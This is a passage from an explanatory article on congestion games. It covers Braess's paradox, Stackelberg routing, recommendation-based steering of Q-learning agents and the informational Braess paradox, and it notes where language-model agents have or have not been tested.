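The free agents always take the bridge and gain the most. If only two agents are controlled, they are worse off than if everyone took the bridge. With six, the controlled agents break even, and with eight or more, everyone gains. The same figures apply if the controlled agents are volunteers with λ = 1, so altruism by only some of the agents helps on this network. An operator who runs many agents for different clients would still have to decide whose trips to lengthen.

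No experiment seems to have tested Stackelberg routing with language models as the travellers. Ezaki and colleagues came closest when they warned only some of their agents, but the agents still chose their own roads. Wang, Shen and colleagues use Stackelberg routing in *Game-Theoretic Multi-LLM Routing for Safer Agents in the Wild* to divide work among several language models, which take the place of the roads.

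### Advice that agents have a reason to follow

A route service usually cannot give orders. Selfish drivers who reason correctly follow its advice only when doing so is in their own interest, which can be the case on two identical roads. If the service advises 25 of the 50 agents to take one road and 25 to take the other, an agent that ignores the advice while the others comply needs 61.6 minutes instead of 60.

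On the Braess network, the bridge route is always the fastest for each agent, so a selfish agent should ignore any advice to avoid it. Advice can help only if agents misjudge the routes, care about others or have learned to respond to the advice itself.

Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan (2025) used that last possibility in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations*. Their agents were 100 to 900 Q-learners, simple programs that keep a table estimating how good each action is, based on results so far. Before each trip, a recommender showed every learner a signal. The signals had no fixed meaning, and each learner kept a separate estimate for every combination of signal and route.

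This gives the recommender a way to influence choices. A learner may rate the bridge highest after most signals but an outer route highest after one of them, because of a few unusually good trips. The recommender can show the learner that signal. The recommender also accounts for how the trip will change the learner's estimates, so that routes that are good for the group keep a high rating. More signals make it more likely that at least one leads to the desired route. A signal that never changed would have no effect, because the learner would use the same estimates every time.

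The researchers ran each setting 40 times, for 10,000 rounds each, on a version of the Braess network where the average trip costs 2 if everyone takes the bridge and 1.5 at the optimum. With 93 signals, the learners came very close to the optimum even in large groups. With three signals, they did about as well as without recommendations. Random signals gave the worst results, and three random signals led the learners to the bad equilibrium.

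The learners do not benefit individually from following the signals. At the optimum, a learner could cut its cost from 1.5 to about 1 by switching to the bridge, so the method works only as long as the learners don't learn this. Carissimo and colleagues expect that it would fail with no-regret learners, and they acknowledge that one could describe it as confusing the agents. Their recommender also has access to every learner's table, which no real service would have. This version of the game is also easier than the one with 18 agents, because leaving a full bridge adds nothing to an agent's cost, whereas it adds 30 in the 18-agent game.

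Nobody appears to have tried this method on language models. Models given the link costs in their prompt would probably be harder to steer than the Q-learners, which knew only the results of their own trips. But GPT-4o often avoided the bridge even when given the costs, so a recommender might be able to make use of a model's mistakes.

### When knowing more roads makes a trip longer

Advice can also tell drivers about roads they did not know. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies nonatomic games in which groups of drivers know different roads and can use only the roads they know. The paradox occurs when learning about another road raises a group's own equilibrium cost.

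In one of their examples, the trip has two stages with two links each, and a direct road bypasses both stages. The first group of drivers knows one link in each stage, the second group knows the other two, and both know the direct road. The first group then learns about the second group's link in the first stage and starts using it. This crowds out the second group, which moves to the direct road. The first group also depends on that road, and the cost of a trip rises from 2.5 to 2.75 for everyone.

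Acemoglu and colleagues proved that this cannot happen on a network made of parts joined end to end, if every route through a part has at least one link that no other route through that part uses. On every other network, some latency functions produce the paradox. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games (2024)* cites a proof that partial altruism cannot increase congestion on the same class of networks if latencies are affine. Few real road networks belong to this class. When drivers have different knowledge and latencies are affine, the total latency at equilibrium is still at most 4/3 of that under the best routing their knowledge allows.

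Two parallel roads belong to this class, so the paradox cannot explain why extra traffic information lengthened some trips in the 50-agent game. The agents in that game already knew both roads and were not in equilibrium.

Up-to-date traffic information does not remove the original paradox either. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual vehicles whose drivers relied on their own past trips or on information like that in a navigation app. A new road could still make everyone slower in both cases.

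A simple way to test the informational paradox on language models would be to describe the bridge to only some agents in the 18-agent network. If two agents know about it and act selfishly, each one's cost falls from 300 to 200, but if all 18 know and do the same, each one's cost rises to 360. In experiments on this network so far, either all the agents have known about the bridge or none have.
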